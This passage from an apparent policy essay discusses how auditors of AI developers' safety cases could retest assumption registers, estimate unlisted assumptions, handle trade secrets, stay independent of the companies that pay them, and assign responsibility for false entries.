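Companies can fill in registers without thinking about the entries. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, even though the industry formally complied with requirements. A dangerous assumption could be as easy to miss in a register with 2,000 entries as it would be with no register.

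Auditors can reduce this problem by retesting entries instead of only reading them. They should always retest the entries that would have the worst effects if false, and choose some of the others at random. If 20 of 200 entries are false, retesting 20 chosen at random gives about an 89% chance of finding at least one false entry. Finding one would be enough to show that the register is unreliable, though most of the false entries would remain undiscovered.

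Auditors cannot retest assumptions that nobody has listed, but they can estimate how many there are with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams list a system's assumptions separately. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's assumptions, so its 30 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 60. Together the teams listed 50 different assumptions, so about 10 are missing.

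This works only if the teams think independently. If neither team has worked in a cold country, both will forget snow, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low. At least one team should therefore include people from outside the developer's field, such as pilots, nurses or road maintenance crews.

### Trade secrets and auditors' pay

AI companies have a stronger reason for secrecy than companies in most industries. Details of how to train a powerful system faster could help a less careful developer, which would be a safety problem. But companies can disclose many important assumptions without revealing anything of commercial value. For example, a competitor would learn very little from reading that test machines are offline, or that the company checked this on Monday.

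When evidence really is sensitive, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An auditor could also publish how many assumptions a conclusion rests on, how many it tested and how many failed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see METR's full report. That would let elected officials judge the evidence, but it is a clumsy substitute for a regulator with routine access.

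The White House accord lets companies hire their own auditors, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. Refusing payment, as METR did, removes only part of the pressure. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and METR had a colleague without the conflict review the work.

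An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI safety argument is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, and few organisations can yet do the work. But if all developers paid into a central fund and someone else chose the auditors, that would remove the most obvious incentive to be lenient.

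### Who should answer for a false entry

Naming an owner for each assumption helps investigators, but that person can also become a scapegoat. Uber's safety driver was the only person convicted over Elaine Herzberg's death, and Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for reports to the regulator. A company could make a junior engineer responsible for every dangerous assumption, even if that engineer has no budget for tests and cannot delay a release.

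The owner should therefore be someone who can order tests and stop the product, and a senior executive should sign any decision to go ahead despite weak evidence. An engineer who records a doubt has done the job properly. If managers then release the product without resolving it, they should answer for that decision. The company should use the register to decide who explains a failure internally, but the register should not affect what the company owes to people it injures.

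An outside auditor should answer for less, and its report should state how much it answers for. If it retested the brakes and carelessly got the figure wrong, it should share responsibility with the manufacturer, as S&P did with the bank. If it wrote that it had accepted the figure without testing it, readers were fairly warned. But an auditor should not escape responsibility by listing every important assumption as untested. Whoever sets the accord's minimum standards could prevent that by naming the assumptions an auditor must test, starting with whether the safeguards are switched on and whether isolated test machines are really offline.
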